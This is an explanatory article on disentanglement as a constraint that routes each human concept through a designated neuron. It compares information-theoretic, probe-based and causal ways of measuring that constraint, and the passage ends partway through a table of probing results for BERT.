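# Disentanglement as a constraint on neurons: routing each concept through a designated part of a network

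## What the constraint asks of a neuron

A neural network computes its outputs using a large set of numbers called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. Nobody writes down the steps between input and answer, and the intermediate numbers seldom correspond to anything a person would recognise. Interpretability research tries to make those steps intelligible, either by studying a network after training or by changing the training so that the network has a readable structure. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a survey of ten open problems in the field, describes one way to do the latter, called disentanglement. The researcher assigns a human concept to one part of a network and requires all the network's information about that concept to pass through that part.

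### The bedroom classifier and equation (5)

The running example is a network that labels a photograph "bedroom". The photograph enters as pixel values, and each layer computes a new list of numbers from the previous list. One position in such a list is a neuron, and the number that a given photograph produces there is the neuron's activation. In image networks, "neuron" usually refers to a channel, which yields a small grid of activations, one for each region of the picture. A layer with 500 neurons turns each photograph into a point in a 500-dimensional space, called the layer's latent space, with one axis per neuron. A concept is a property that a person can name and label in the data, such as an object ("bed" or "lamp"), a material, or the weather.

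Rudin and colleagues illustrate an ideal latent space in which one axis represents "lamp", another "bed", and others "nightstand" and "curtain". A photograph of a bedroom produces high activations on the bed and lamp axes, which later layers use to produce the label. A person can then see that the network classified the picture as a bedroom because it detected a bed and a lamp. Ordinary training does not guarantee this arrangement. Information about beds may be spread across the whole layer, and a single neuron may respond to unrelated things. Their survey reproduces a 2014 example of a neuron that responded strongly to both dining tables and Greek-style buildings.

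The constraint that would rule this scattering out is equation (5) of the survey. For a concept c, a neuron neur and the layer l that contains the neuron, it reads:

Signal(c, neur) = Signal(c, l)

The left side is the signal of the concept that passes through the neuron, and the right side is the signal that passes through the whole layer. Rudin and colleagues intend the equality to mean that all signal about c in layer l passes only through that one neuron. They specify Signal only as a measure of similarity between its two arguments, and the strength of the guarantee depends on which measure is chosen. The comparison between neuron and layer distinguishes the constraint from an ordinary requirement that neurons be good detectors. A neuron may detect lamps without error and still fall short of the stated intent, because other neurons in the layer may also carry lamp information.

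An earlier version of the idea comes from neuroscience. Around 1969 Jerry Lettvin told his students at MIT an invented story about brain cells that responded only to a person's mother, and "grandmother cell" became the usual name for a neuron that stands for one particular person or thing. The term began largely as a joke, though Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed something similar a few years earlier. In 2005 researchers who recorded from patients with epilepsy reported neurons that fired for Jennifer Aniston or for Halle Berry, and in Berry's case for her written name as well as her picture. The recordings could not rule out that other cells responded to the same person, and the researchers interpreted them as evidence of sparse coding, in which relatively few neurons respond to each thing. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) still treats the correspondence between single neurons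 and single concepts as a fundamental question for both brains and artificial networks. Rudin and colleagues make this correspondence a design requirement. Their constraint would deliberately produce a "Grandmother node", whether or not one would arise by itself.

### Why a lamp classifier is not enough

Rudin and colleagues prefer to encourage whatever information the network uses about lamps to follow one path. They reject the easier way to get a lamp neuron, which is to train one neuron to tell pictures with lamps from pictures without them. Recognising bedrooms may depend only on the light a lamp gives off, not on the shape of its body, so forcing a neuron to recognise lamp bodies could make the classifier worse at recognising bedrooms.

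The survey later adds a different objection, that detecting a concept accurately doesn't show where else in the network information about it is carried. A network can classify every concept correctly while the activations of its concept neurons remain correlated with one another, and information about lamps, for example, can still pass through other parts of the layer.

The first of these objections is less clear-cut in practice than in theory. To tie a neuron to "lamp", the researcher still needs pictures labelled for lamps, and those labels mark the object but not its light. A method that follows the survey's advice has to use the labels to choose which neuron the information passes through, without also specifying what that information must be.

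### Penalties and constraints

Equation (5) is one instance of a general template. Rudin and colleagues define an interpretable model as one that obeys a set of constraints, specific to its domain, that make the model, its predictions or the data easier for people to understand. The training problem then becomes:

minimise over f in F: (1/n) Σ Loss(f, zᵢ) + C · InterpretabilityPenalty(f), subject to InterpretabilityConstraint(f)

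Here f is a candidate model, F is the family of models under consideration, and z₁ to zₙ are the training examples. Loss measures how badly the model does on an example. A hard interpretability constraint excludes any model that violates it, however accurate the model is. A soft interpretability penalty keeps such models in consideration but adds a penalty for the violation, weighted by the constant C.

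Decision trees, which classify by a sequence of yes-or-no questions, illustrate the difference between a hard constraint and a soft penalty. A tree is easier to read when it has fewer end points, or leaves. To keep the number down, a designer could impose a hard limit of, say, nine leaves, or a soft penalty that adds a fixed amount to the total being minimised for each leaf. With the penalty, the optimiser adds a leaf only where it reduces the loss by more than that amount.

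Disentanglement can likewise be a hard constraint or a penalty. As an equality, equation (5) is a hard constraint and admits only networks for which its two sides match. A designer could instead include the gap between the two sides in the penalty. Training would then leave some lamp signal outside the lamp neuron wherever the gain in accuracy outweighed the added penalty, so anyone who reads the lamp neuron needs to know how large the remaining gap is. The designer can choose C by cross-validation, which compares candidate values on examples held back from training, or by deciding how much accuracy to give up for readability.

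Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that the work may still be difficult with the template. The optimisation may be computationally hard, and settling on a definition of interpretability may take several rounds with domain experts. Even a solution might not be interpretable enough to use.

### Why build the property in

The alternative is to train a network without such constraints and explain it afterwards. Rudin and colleagues advise against this for high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model is possible, though they say interpretability is probably unnecessary for advertising. An explanation of a finished network is usually a simpler approximation of it. The approximation must be wrong somewhere, because otherwise one could use it instead of the network. When the explanation and the network disagree with common sense, the user cannot easily tell which is wrong.

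They also criticise saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that a prediction depends on, by comparing them to an estate agent who says that a price comes from the roof and the backyard but doesn't explain how either affected it. An interpretable agent would show comparable houses and work through the calculation.

Five years later, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) made the complaint more sharply in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. Researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that reads a concept from a network's activations, and treat its success as a sign that the network represents the concept. But the probe shows only that the information is present, and the network may not use it. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues attribute the problem to ordinary training, which doesn't require representations to divide into meaningful units, so later analysis searches for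 a structure that training never created.

That case is somewhat one-sided. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) survey ways to build interpretability into language models. They point out that some methods for already trained networks intervene on internal components and observe the effect on the output, which does test whether the network uses those components. But they caution that such findings are very fine-grained and hard to assemble into an account of the whole model. They distinguish the two approaches by whether the interpretable components lie on the path of computation, so that modifying them directly changes the output.

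Researchers disagree more about the constraint's drawbacks. Rudin and colleagues hold that no scientific evidence supports a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, once one counts the errors people catch by reading the model. They also argue that many problems admit a large set of models with nearly equal accuracy, and that a large set is more likely to contain an interpretable one. Gao and colleagues are less optimistic about language models. They list an "alignment tax" as a drawback of methods that tie internal variables to human concepts, because the restriction may limit what the model can express or require extra labelling.

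The measurements of Madsen and colleagues fall between these positions. At Guide Labs, a company that builds such models, they inserted a layer of concepts between the body of a language model and its output. Across three orders of magnitude of training compute, this layer shifted the scaling curves by a small, constant amount. Their Steerling-8B came within roughly 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size that used about 2 to 16 times more training compute. These are the developer's own figures. A concept in Steerling-8B is also a direction in the latent space, which may involve many neurons, and part of each prediction comes from a residual that belongs to no concept. The results are therefore good evidence that interpretability constraints can work at scale, but much weaker evidence that each concept can have its own neuron.

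### Two senses of disentanglement

"Disentanglement" had an established meaning before 2021 that is still in use. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, wanted representations that disentangle the factors of variation behind the data. An image, for example, results from light sources, the shapes of objects and the materials of surfaces, which interact, so a shadow can look like the edge of an object. A disentangled representation would separate these causes. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, describe the usual formal model, which first samples a set of factors z from a distribution P(z) and then samples the observation x from P(x|z). The aim is a representation of x in which a change to one factor changes one component.

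In *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) define disentanglement in terms of transformations instead of factors. They imagine a grid on which a single object moves horizontally or vertically and changes colour. A representation of this world is disentangled if it splits into independent subspaces for colour, horizontal position and vertical position, and each transformation affects only its own subspace. The colour subspace may have one dimension or several, and its axes may be rotated in any way, so the definition does not require a neuron dedicated to colour.

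In this older sense, disentanglement relates a representation to the process that produced the data, whereas equation (5) relates a neuron to its layer. If the bedroom classifier discards all information about lamps before layer l, both sides of the equation are zero and the constraint holds. Bengio and colleagues would consider that layer a poor result, because they advise disentangling as many factors as possible while discarding as little information as is practical.

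The two senses also treat correlated concepts differently. Much of the older work defines its factors as statistically independent, but beds and lamps are not, because they tend to appear in the same rooms. Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, give the example of a variable that encodes the shape of a banana, which also reveals that the colour is probably yellow, however good the encoder. They therefore ask whether the rest of the representation adds anything about a factor once the value of its own variable is known. This condition is the closest in the older literature to equation (5). *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) also drops independence, and instead requires each factor to have its own distinct effect on the data.

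Rudin and colleagues themselves mix the senses of disentanglement when they describe their ideal latent space as made of disjoint data-generation factors and cite Higgins and colleagues for it. This confusion affects measurement. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, found that metrics from the older tradition are unsuitable for networks that learn named concepts.

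### Concepts chosen in advance and concepts the network must find

In the supervised version of the problem, the researcher chooses which concepts should have neurons. Training then requires a concept dataset, a collection of examples labelled for each concept, to tie neurons to concepts. Concept whitening, a method by members of Rudin's group, works this way. A layer of 500 neurons would need samples of 500 concepts, and the chosen concepts may still leave out an important one. When the same researchers worked with a public collection of skin-lesion images, they found that its labelled attributes might lack the key concept their model used to judge malignancy. Continuous properties such as a patient's age or a tumour's size are also difficult, because the methods available in 2021 handled only concepts that were present or absent, or that a set of typical examples could represent.

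In the unsupervised version, no one has specified the concept c in equation (5), but it must still be a real concept. Rudin and colleagues have two situations in mind. In ordinary photographs, the concepts are familiar but too numerous to label, and existing labels cover objects more than things like lighting or furniture style. In materials science, the concepts may be unknown. Their example is a network that predicts from a material's repeating cell, made of stiff and soft constituents, whether the material blocks certain frequencies. They hope individual neurons will come to represent geometric patterns that no one has named yet.

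This search had relied mainly on statistical independence, which worked on faces and single objects. Rudin and colleagues suggest that it failed on whole scenes partly because things like beds and lamps occur together, so independence divides the concepts wrongly. A room may also contain two lamps, which a single continuous feature cannot easily encode.

Locatello and colleagues had already proved a more general limit. Given independent factors z, there are infinitely many one-to-one transformations that mix every factor into every component and still leave the distribution unchanged. A model built on the mixed factors generates the same images as one built on the original factors, so an algorithm given only images cannot distinguish the two models. A representation that separates the factors of one model must therefore entangle those of the other. Assumptions about the model and the data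 can remove this ambiguity, and the 2026 proposal about distinct effects is one such assumption. The assumptions used at the time were not enough in practice. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven data sets, and random seeds and tuning settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They also could not identify the well-disentangled models without labels.

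Checking the result also requires labels. A researcher can withhold the labels of some known objects during training and then look for neurons that match those objects. This test does not work for the patterns in the materials example, because the materials scientists do not know what those patterns are either.

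## What "signal" can mean and what the equation then guarantees

Rudin and colleagues describe the Signal in equation (5) both as something that "passes through" a neuron or layer and as a similarity between the concept and that part of the network. The first description suggests altering the neuron and observing the output, while the second suggests a statistical comparison between the concept's labels and a set of activations. Four measures are plausible: activation along an axis, mutual information, the information that a limited reader can extract, and causal effect on the output.

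The survey directly supports only activation as the meaning of "signal", and Rudin and colleagues give no formula for it. Other authors developed the two information measures for other purposes, so applying them to equation (5) is an interpretation of the constraint, not a published result. The simple formulas for activation and causal effect are also interpretations.

### Activation along an axis

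Rudin and colleagues want the lamp neuron to activate if and only if the network finds information about lamps in the picture. One way to measure this is to average each neuron's activation over photographs with lamps and subtract its average over photographs without them. The differences, one per neuron, form an arrow in the latent space. The neuron's signal is the arrow's length along the lamp axis, and the layer's signal is the length of the whole arrow. The constraint requires the two signals to be equal, which happens only if lamps leave the average of every other neuron unchanged. If lamps raise the lamp neuron's average by 4 and one other neuron's by 3, and the rest stay the same, the signals are 4 and 5 and the constraint fails.

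This is a weak guarantee, because an average can stay the same while the activations change. Suppose a second neuron is always 0 for rooms without lamps, and +1 or −1 equally often for rooms with them. Its average is 0 either way, so by the activation measure, it carries no lamp signal. But you can tell exactly which rooms have lamps by squaring the activation.

Equation (5) also doesn't guarantee the desired neuron, one that activates "if and only if" there are lamps. A neuron that responds to every lamp and to half of all beds violates the "only if" part, but no term in the equation measures what else a neuron responds to.

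### Mutual information and the chain rule

Mutual information captures every form of statistical dependence, so it would detect the neuron that alternates between +1 and −1. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) argued that mutual information is the natural way to formalize how much a representation encodes about a property. The paper studied grammatical properties, such as whether "love" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence.

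The definition starts from entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits:

H(c) = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

If half of all photographs contain a lamp, the entropy of "lamp" is 1 bit. The conditional entropy H(c | z) is the average uncertainty about c that remains once z is known. Mutual information is the reduction:

I(c; z) = H(c) − H(c | z)

It is zero exactly when c and z are independent, and it cannot exceed H(c).

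Let n be the activation of the designated neuron and r the activations of the rest of the layer, so that the layer is the pair (n, r). Adding and subtracting H(c | n) gives the chain rule:

I(c; n, r) = H(c) − H(c | n, r)
= [H(c) − H(c | n)] + [H(c | n) − H(c | n, r)]
= I(c; n) + I(c; r | n)

The left side is the signal in the layer, and I(c; n) is the signal in the neuron. Equation (5) therefore holds exactly when

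I(c; r | n) = 0.

This remaining term is the conditional mutual information, the amount that the rest of the layer adds about the concept once the neuron's value is known. It is never negative and measures any violation in bits. Pimentel and colleagues proved a more general identity for any function of a representation, such as selecting a single neuron. The information that the function loses about a property equals the information that the full representation adds about that property once the function's output is known.

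Almudévar and Ortega proposed this condition for dependent factors and named it representations-invariance. Here it is called sufficiency, because the designated neuron contains all the information the layer has about its concept. In a layer of 500 neurons, once you know the lamp neuron's value, you learn nothing more about lamps from the other 499.

The stated intent, that lamp signal should pass only through the lamp neuron, also requires exclusivity, I(c; r) = 0, so that the rest of the layer carries nothing about lamps. Both requirements fit into one equation:

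I(c; n) − I(c; r) = I(c; n, r)

The neuron's information about c cannot exceed the layer's, and I(c; r) cannot be negative, so this equality holds only if the neuron is sufficient and the rest of the layer carries no information about c. Equation (5) lacks the subtracted term.

Equation (5) does not guarantee purity. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) distinguish a component that encodes all the information about a concept from one that encodes only that information. They write the "only" condition as I(n; x | c) = 0, where x is the input. This means that once the concept's value is known, the neuron provides no further information about the photograph. They point out that a component trained only to predict its concept could encode the entire input and still meet its objective. Such a neuron would also satisfy equation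 (5).

Strict purity may be more than a designer wants. If the labels record only whether a lamp is present, a neuron that responds more strongly to brighter lamps is impure. This conflicts with the advice of Rudin and colleagues to let the network use a lamp's light. Almudévar and Ortega split the requirement into two conditions. The first excludes extra information about the other named factors, and the second excludes extra information about nuisances, such as shadows or the background, that don't matter for the task. They proved that strict purity implies both. A designer who only wants to keep information about beds out of the lamp neuron can impose only the first condition and let the neuron respond to brightness.

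### Four layers with two neurons

Small examples show that a layer can have some of these properties without the others. Let A be 1 if a photograph contains a lamp, and let B be 1 if it contains a bed. Half the photographs contain a lamp, and half contain a bed. Let R be a random bit unrelated to either. Each layer has two neurons, and the first is the designated lamp neuron. A and B are independent except in the layer named Correlation, where they agree in 90% of photographs.

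| Layer | Lamp neuron | Other neuron | Bits about A in lamp neuron | Bits about A in other neuron | Bits about A in layer | Equation (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | A | A | 1 | 1 | 1 | holds |
| Split | A xor R | R | 0 | 0 | 1 | fails |
| Mixture | 2A + B | R | 1 | 0 | 1 | holds |
| Correlation | A | B | 1 | 0.53 | 1 | holds |

In Copy, both neurons contain the lamp bit. The lamp neuron is sufficient because the second copy adds nothing, and equation (5) holds as 1 = 1. But later layers can take their lamp information entirely from the other neuron. Someone who reads the lamp neuron will learn whether the layer has detected a lamp, but may be wrong about how the network uses that information.

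Trained networks do contain such duplication. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, used short biographies to look for gender and profession in BERT, a language model. The directions found by a standard linear classifier retained as much information about each concept as the full representation, but much of that information also remained outside those directions. The study examined subspaces spanned by several directions, not single neurons, but the problem is the same.

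Split uses exclusive-or, written xor, which gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. Because R is random, A xor R is also random, so neither the lamp neuron nor R carries any information about lamps on its own. Together they determine A exactly, so the layer carries 1 bit and the equation fails by that full bit. The other neuron meets the exclusivity condition, I(A; r) = 0, even though the network cannot recover the lamp without it. Meeting that condition therefore doesn't show that the lamp neuron carries information about lamps, which has to be checked separately.

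In Mixture, the lamp neuron takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3. A value of 2 or more means there is a lamp, and an odd value means there is a bed. The neuron is sufficient for lamps, and the rest of the layer carries no information about them, so this layer satisfies even the stronger equation with the subtracted term. It still isn't pure, because the neuron also carries a full bit about beds.

Suppose one neuron detects lamps perfectly and another detects beds perfectly, but lamps and beds usually occur together. Knowing whether a bed is present then leaves only 0.47 bits of uncertainty about whether a lamp is, so the bed neuron carries the other 0.53 bits of lamp information. Under the plain exclusivity condition, this layer leaks. Plain exclusivity is the wrong requirement for correlated concepts, because no training method could remove the leak without making the bed neuron worse at detecting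 beds.

The solution is to condition on B. One measures lamp information separately among photographs with beds and among photographs without them, then averages the two results. Within each group the bed neuron is constant, so it carries nothing about lamps:

I(A; r | B) = 0

The condition still detects real leakage. If the second neuron held a copy of A instead of B, it would carry 0.47 bits about lamps after conditioning. Conditioning also shows that the lamp neuron is pure, since it carries no information about beds once A is known. Almudévar and Ortega use conditioning to make their purity condition workable when factors are dependent, as in their yellow banana example. Concept whitening, which decorrelates its concept axes, faces the same correlations.

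Conditioning also matters for equation (5) when neurons make mistakes. Suppose the lamp neuron is wrong for a random 10% of photographs, so that it carries 0.53 bits about lamps, while the bed neuron remains perfect. Together the two neurons carry 0.74 bits about lamps, because a bed is evidence of a lamp. The two sides of the equation then differ by 0.21 bits, although no other neuron detects lamps. Conditioned on B, both sides equal 0.21 bits and the equation holds. Since trained neurons do make mistakes and everyday concepts are correlated, an unconditioned test would reject many layers that work as intended. To condition, the researcher also needs labels for beds and any other concept correlated with lamps.

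### Redundancy and synergy

Copy and Split are versions of standard examples in information theory. In *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (2010), Williams and Beer used two copies to illustrate redundancy and exclusive-or to illustrate synergy. Redundant information is available from either source, while synergistic information is available only from both sources together (*Reconsidering unique information*, 2014). Williams and Beer's general theory, partial information decomposition, divides the information two sources carry about a variable into redundant information, synergistic information and the information unique to each source.

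Tokui and Sato (2021), in *Disentanglement Analysis with Partial Information Decomposition*, applied the theory to one component of a representation and all the others. For the lamp neuron and the rest of the layer, the decomposition is:

I(c; n, r) = Redundant + Unique(n) + Unique(r) + Synergistic
I(c; n) = Redundant + Unique(n)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the gap in equation (5), which is Unique(r) + Synergistic. The equation therefore removes synergy and any lamp information found only in the rest of the layer, but does not limit redundancy. Tokui and Sato have a stricter ideal, in which the unique information of one component is as large as possible and the other three terms are small. This matches the stated intent of Rudin and colleagues.

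An older measure combines the two effects in one number, I(c; n) + I(c; r) − I(c; n, r), often called co-information. It is +1 for Copy and −1 for Split. Researchers traditionally took a positive value as a sign of redundancy and a negative one as a sign of synergy, according to *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016). But Williams and Beer showed that the number is redundancy minus synergy, so a layer with one bit of each would score zero and seem to have neither.

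The theory's equations leave one quantity undetermined, and researchers still disagree about how to define it. In an example from Williams and Beer, a room has no lamp, a floor lamp or a table lamp, with equal probability. One neuron registers only whether there is a table lamp, and the other only whether there is a floor lamp. Each carries 0.92 bits about the three-way concept, and together they carry 1.58 bits. Under Williams and Beer's definition, 0.58 bits are redundant and 0.33 are synergistic. Tokui and Sato's bounds, which apply under every definition, allow the redundancy to be anywhere between 0.25 and 0.92 bits.

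The dispute does not affect Equation (5), because its gap uses only ordinary mutual information. The gap here is 0.67 bits under any definition. Where the equation holds, the bounds on the redundancy are equal, so the redundancy must be exactly I(c; r), all the information that the rest of the layer carries about the concept. The bounds are also equal in the four small layers.

The theory also shows why r has to be the whole remainder of the layer. Suppose three neurons hold A, A xor R, and R. The first is the lamp neuron. Each of the other two carries zero bits about lamps alone, but together they contain a complete second copy. Tokui and Sato give a similar example, in which some components separate the factors cleanly while others hold a rotated duplicate. They found that measures that compare components one at a time can miss the duplicate.

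### What a limited reader can extract

Mutual information does not measure how hard it is to recover a concept. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with intercepted messages in an enemy's code. The messages have high mutual information with the enemy's plans, because unlimited computation could decipher them, but they may be useless to anyone who has to act on them tomorrow.

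Xu and colleagues therefore specify the reader, meaning the set V of models allowed to predict the concept. For each model f in V, they compute the average of −log f[z](c), which is large when the model gives low probability to what turns out to be true. The lowest average that any model in V can reach is the V-entropy, H_V(c | z). V-information is the improvement over predicting without z:

I_V(z → c) = H_V(c) − H_V(c | z)

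If V contains every possible function, this equals mutual information. If V contains only linear predictions with a fixed Gaussian error, it equals R², the share of variance explained by a linear regression, up to a scale factor. A researcher who measures signal as the squared correlation between a lamp label and an activation has therefore restricted V to linear predictions, perhaps without meaning to.

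Unlike mutual information, V-information from z to c can differ from V-information from c to z, and computation can increase it. Each layer of an ordinary feedforward network can only preserve or lose mutual information about lamps, but it can make that information easier to use, much as deciphering a message does. Under this measure, a layer near the output may carry more lamp signal than the pixels.

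The chain rule survives the change. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extended V-information to several inputs and defined what one input adds to another:

I_V(r → c | n) = H_V(c | n) − H_V(c | n, r)

Equation (5) then holds exactly when this quantity is zero. The result requires a reader that can ignore an input, as a linear model can by giving it zero weight. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses a similar conditional measure to compare representations, and notes that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information but low usable information.

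The same layer can therefore pass under one measure and fail under the other. Suppose the reader is logistic regression, a linear model that outputs probabilities. In Split, it extracts 0 bits about lamps from the lamp neuron and 0 bits from the whole layer, because no weighted sum of two bits reproduces exclusive-or. The equation holds, even though the next few layers could easily compute the exclusive-or and use the information about lamps.

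The equation can also hold for mutual information but fail for logistic regression. Suppose the designated neuron for beds holds 2A + B, and the other neuron holds A. The designated neuron determines B exactly, so the equation holds for mutual information. But B alternates between 0 and 1 as the neuron's value rises from 0 to 3, so logistic regression on that neuron extracts only about 0.15 bits. Logistic regression on both neurons can subtract twice the second from the first and recover the full bit, so the equation fails by about 0.85 bits.

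Pimentel et al. and Hewitt et al. disagree about which measure to prefer. Pimentel et al. argue that researchers should always use the best-performing probe, however complex, because it gives the closest estimate of mutual information. They accept the awkward consequence that BERT's representation of a sentence contains no more information about grammar than the sentence itself, so they question whether probing is well founded. Hewitt et al. conclude instead that mutual information is the wrong thing to estimate, because it doesn't measure how accessible the network makes grammar.

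For equation (5), the position of Hewitt and colleagues seems more useful, because the constraint is meant to control what the layers after l receive, and those layers are themselves a limited reader. V should therefore match what those layers can compute. A linear reader is too weak for a deep network, as Split shows. Restricting the reader also helps with estimation. Mutual information is hard to estimate from samples when there are many neurons, but Xu and colleagues proved bounds on the estimation error of V-information that shrink as the sample grows, provided V isn't too complex.

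### Causal effect on the output

The information measures describe what later layers could use. A causal measure describes what they do use. Let f(n, r) be the probability that the network assigns to "bedroom". A photograph with a lamp produces the activations n and r, and the same photograph with the lamp edited out produces n′ and r′. The causal signals are then:

Neuron: f(n, r) − f(n′, r)
Layer: f(n, r) − f(n′, r′)

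They are equal when f(n′, r) = f(n′, r′), meaning that once the lamp neuron has its no-lamp value, changing the rest of the layer to match has no further effect on the output.

Whether the Copy layer passes this test depends on what later layers read. If they respond when either neuron is 1, resetting the lamp neuron alone changes nothing, since the copy still triggers the response. The neuron's signal is then 0 but the layer's is not, so the equation fails. If later layers read only the lamp neuron, the equation holds and the copy is harmless. Mutual information gives the same result for both networks, so the causal measure better matches the survey's description of signal that passes through a neuron.

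This measure also has drawbacks. Removing a lamp from a room also removes its light from the walls, so a neuron that responds to bright walls would count as part of the lamp signal. The result also depends on the chosen output. A network may carry a lot of lamp information that never affects the label "bedroom", and this measure would miss all of it. Naowarat and colleagues mention a causal framework that Huang and co-authors proposed in 2024 for concepts in large language models, but they did not use it because it relies on properties of text generation that BERT and speech models lack.

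Impurity causes problems when a person sets the neuron's value by hand. Almudévar and colleagues describe a common practice in concept bottleneck models, which have a designated component for each concept. To switch a concept off or on, the user sets its component to the 5th or 95th percentile of its usual values. For the Mixture neuron, these percentiles are 0 and 3. Setting it to 3 to add a lamp also adds a bed, whatever the photograph contains.

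### Layers that satisfy the equation too easily

A layer that has lost the concept still satisfies equation (5), because both sides are zero. To exclude this case, Almudévar and Ortega add a separate property called explicitness. A layer is explicit when the input adds no information about the concept once the layer is known, I(c; x | l) = 0. They prove that a component retains everything the input reveals about a factor if and only if the layer is explicit and the component satisfies their version of equation (5).

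The gap matters most when a designer turns the constraint into a penalty. A penalty on I(c; n, r) − I(c; n) falls when the lamp neuron absorbs lamp information from its neighbours, but it also falls when the layer discards that information. If lamps do little to help classify bedrooms, discarding the information may be the easier way to reduce the penalty. Full explicitness would prevent this, but it would also force the layer to keep lamp details that the classifier doesn't need. A less restrictive safeguard is to report the layer's total signal next to the gap. A gap of 0.01 bits is a good result if the layer carries 0.9 bits about lamps, but if the layer carries only 0.01 bits, the same gap means that the lamp neuron carries none of them.

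Unlimited numerical precision creates the opposite problem, because it lets one neuron carry too much information. A neuron could assign a different whole number to every photograph. Its value would then identify the photograph and so determine everything the photograph contains. If signal is measured by mutual information, this one neuron satisfies equation (5) for lamps, beds, curtains and every other concept at once, although no person could read anything from it. Hewitt and colleagues use a similar example to argue against mutual information, noting that a representation that gives each sentence its own integer has the same mutual information with any property as BERT's representation does.

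Something close to this occurs in language models, though across many neurons instead of one. Pimentel and colleagues assumed that BERT never gives two sentences the same representation, explicitly ignoring the limited precision of computer arithmetic. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) studies the same property in models that generate text, and *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) credits Nikolaou and colleagues with a proof that different inputs give different hidden states, under conditions that GPT-2 meets. The hidden states at the last layer then determine the whole input, and the remaining difficulty is recovering it from them efficiently. Where this holds, the layer has lost no mutual information about any concept, however hard training has made that concept to extract.

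On real hardware, a neuron that outputs a 16-bit number has at most 65,536 possible values, so it can carry at most 16 bits, which is still enough for 16 independent yes-or-no concepts. A channel in an image network holds a grid of such numbers, so it can carry correspondingly more. V-information addresses the problem more directly, because a reader with limited decoding power cannot decode an arbitrary numbering of photographs. A purity requirement would also exclude the neuron that numbers the photographs.

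Skip connections, which carry activations past one or more layers and rejoin the network later, can let information bypass the constraint, and no measure of signal at the chosen layer can detect this. Rudin and colleagues describe an ideal in which all information about a concept "up to that point in the network" travels through its neuron. This is at least possible in a simple chain of layers, since everything that reaches the output must pass through layer l. With a skip connection around layer l, the output also depends on earlier activations that bypass it. The lamp neuron could then be sufficient, exclusive and pure within its layer while the classifier gets its lamp information through the skip connection. Layer l could even contain no lamp information, satisfying the equation as 0 = 0, while the network's output depends heavily on lamps.

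Rudin and colleagues do not discuss this case, but the remedy follows from the structure of the network. The equation has to apply to a set of activations that every path from input to output crosses. In a residual network, where each block's result is added to the activations that bypassed it, the equation has to apply to the sum, because the block's result alone leaves out the bypassing activations. If a network sends early activations directly to much later layers, the set has to include those activations too. In a language model built from transformer layers, the right side of equation (5) has to cover the activations at every position in the text, because later layers can use information from other positions.

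## How to test where a concept is carried

To test equation (5) on a trained network, a researcher can train one probe to detect lamps from the lamp neuron and another to detect them from the whole layer. If the two are equally accurate, the neuron is sufficient, at least for readers no more capable than the probes. A third probe, trained on the other 499 neurons, checks whether information about lamps has leaked into them. Since probes cannot show which information the network uses, the researcher also has to change activations while the network runs and observe the output.

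### Four scores from probes

Naowarat and colleagues turned these comparisons into four scores. The scores apply to any subspace (a set of directions in the latent space), the simplest case being a designated neuron, which is a single direction along one axis. Retention is the accuracy of a probe that reads the concept from inside the subspace, and leakage is the accuracy of a probe that reads it from everything outside. Purity is the error rate of a probe that tries to read a second concept from inside the subspace, and interference is the error rate of a probe that tries to read that second concept from outside.

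A raw score means little without a reference point. If 70% of photographs contain a lamp, a leakage of 70% is the best possible score, because a probe can reach it by always predicting "lamp". Naowarat and colleagues therefore compare each score with the score from the whole layer and the score from always predicting the most common class.

| Score | Best value | Worst value | Property it tests |
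|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | accuracy on the whole layer | accuracy of guessing | sufficiency |
| Leakage | accuracy of guessing | accuracy on the whole layer | exclusivity |
| Purity | error of guessing | error on the whole layer | purity, for one other concept |
| Interference | error on the whole layer | error of guessing | none of the three |

Retention reaches its best value when equation (5) holds, with signal measured as probe accuracy. The purity score is narrower than strict purity because it covers only the second concept and ignores properties such as brightness or shadows. Interference, which has no counterpart in the equation, measures how much the layer's information about beds depends on the lamp neuron. In the Mixture layer, the lamp neuron holds 2A + B, so removing it also removes the information about beds, and interference is as bad as possible. If another neuron also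 registered beds, purity would still be poor but interference would be low.

The scores reflect only what the probes can detect. Naowarat and colleagues used linear probes, although the definitions also allow non-linear ones. A linear probe detects no lamps anywhere in the Split layer, so retention and leakage would both be at chance level, and both would count as ideal. The researchers caution against interpreting the scores when accuracy on the whole layer is low.

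### Gender and profession in BERT

Naowarat and colleagues first applied the scores to the BERT biographies, which have labels for 2 genders and 28 professions. BERT converted each biography into one vector. The team used one part of the data to find the subspaces, another to train the probes and a third to test them. Logistic regression finds the directions that best separate the classes. LEACE, a method for erasing concepts, finds the directions that must be removed for linear probes to fail. All figures are percentages.

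| Concept and method | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, best possible | 99.1 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| Gender, logistic regression | 99.3 | 98.7 | 70.0 | 25.5 |
| Gender, LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| Profession, best possible | 74.7 | 30.0 | 46.5 | 0.9 |
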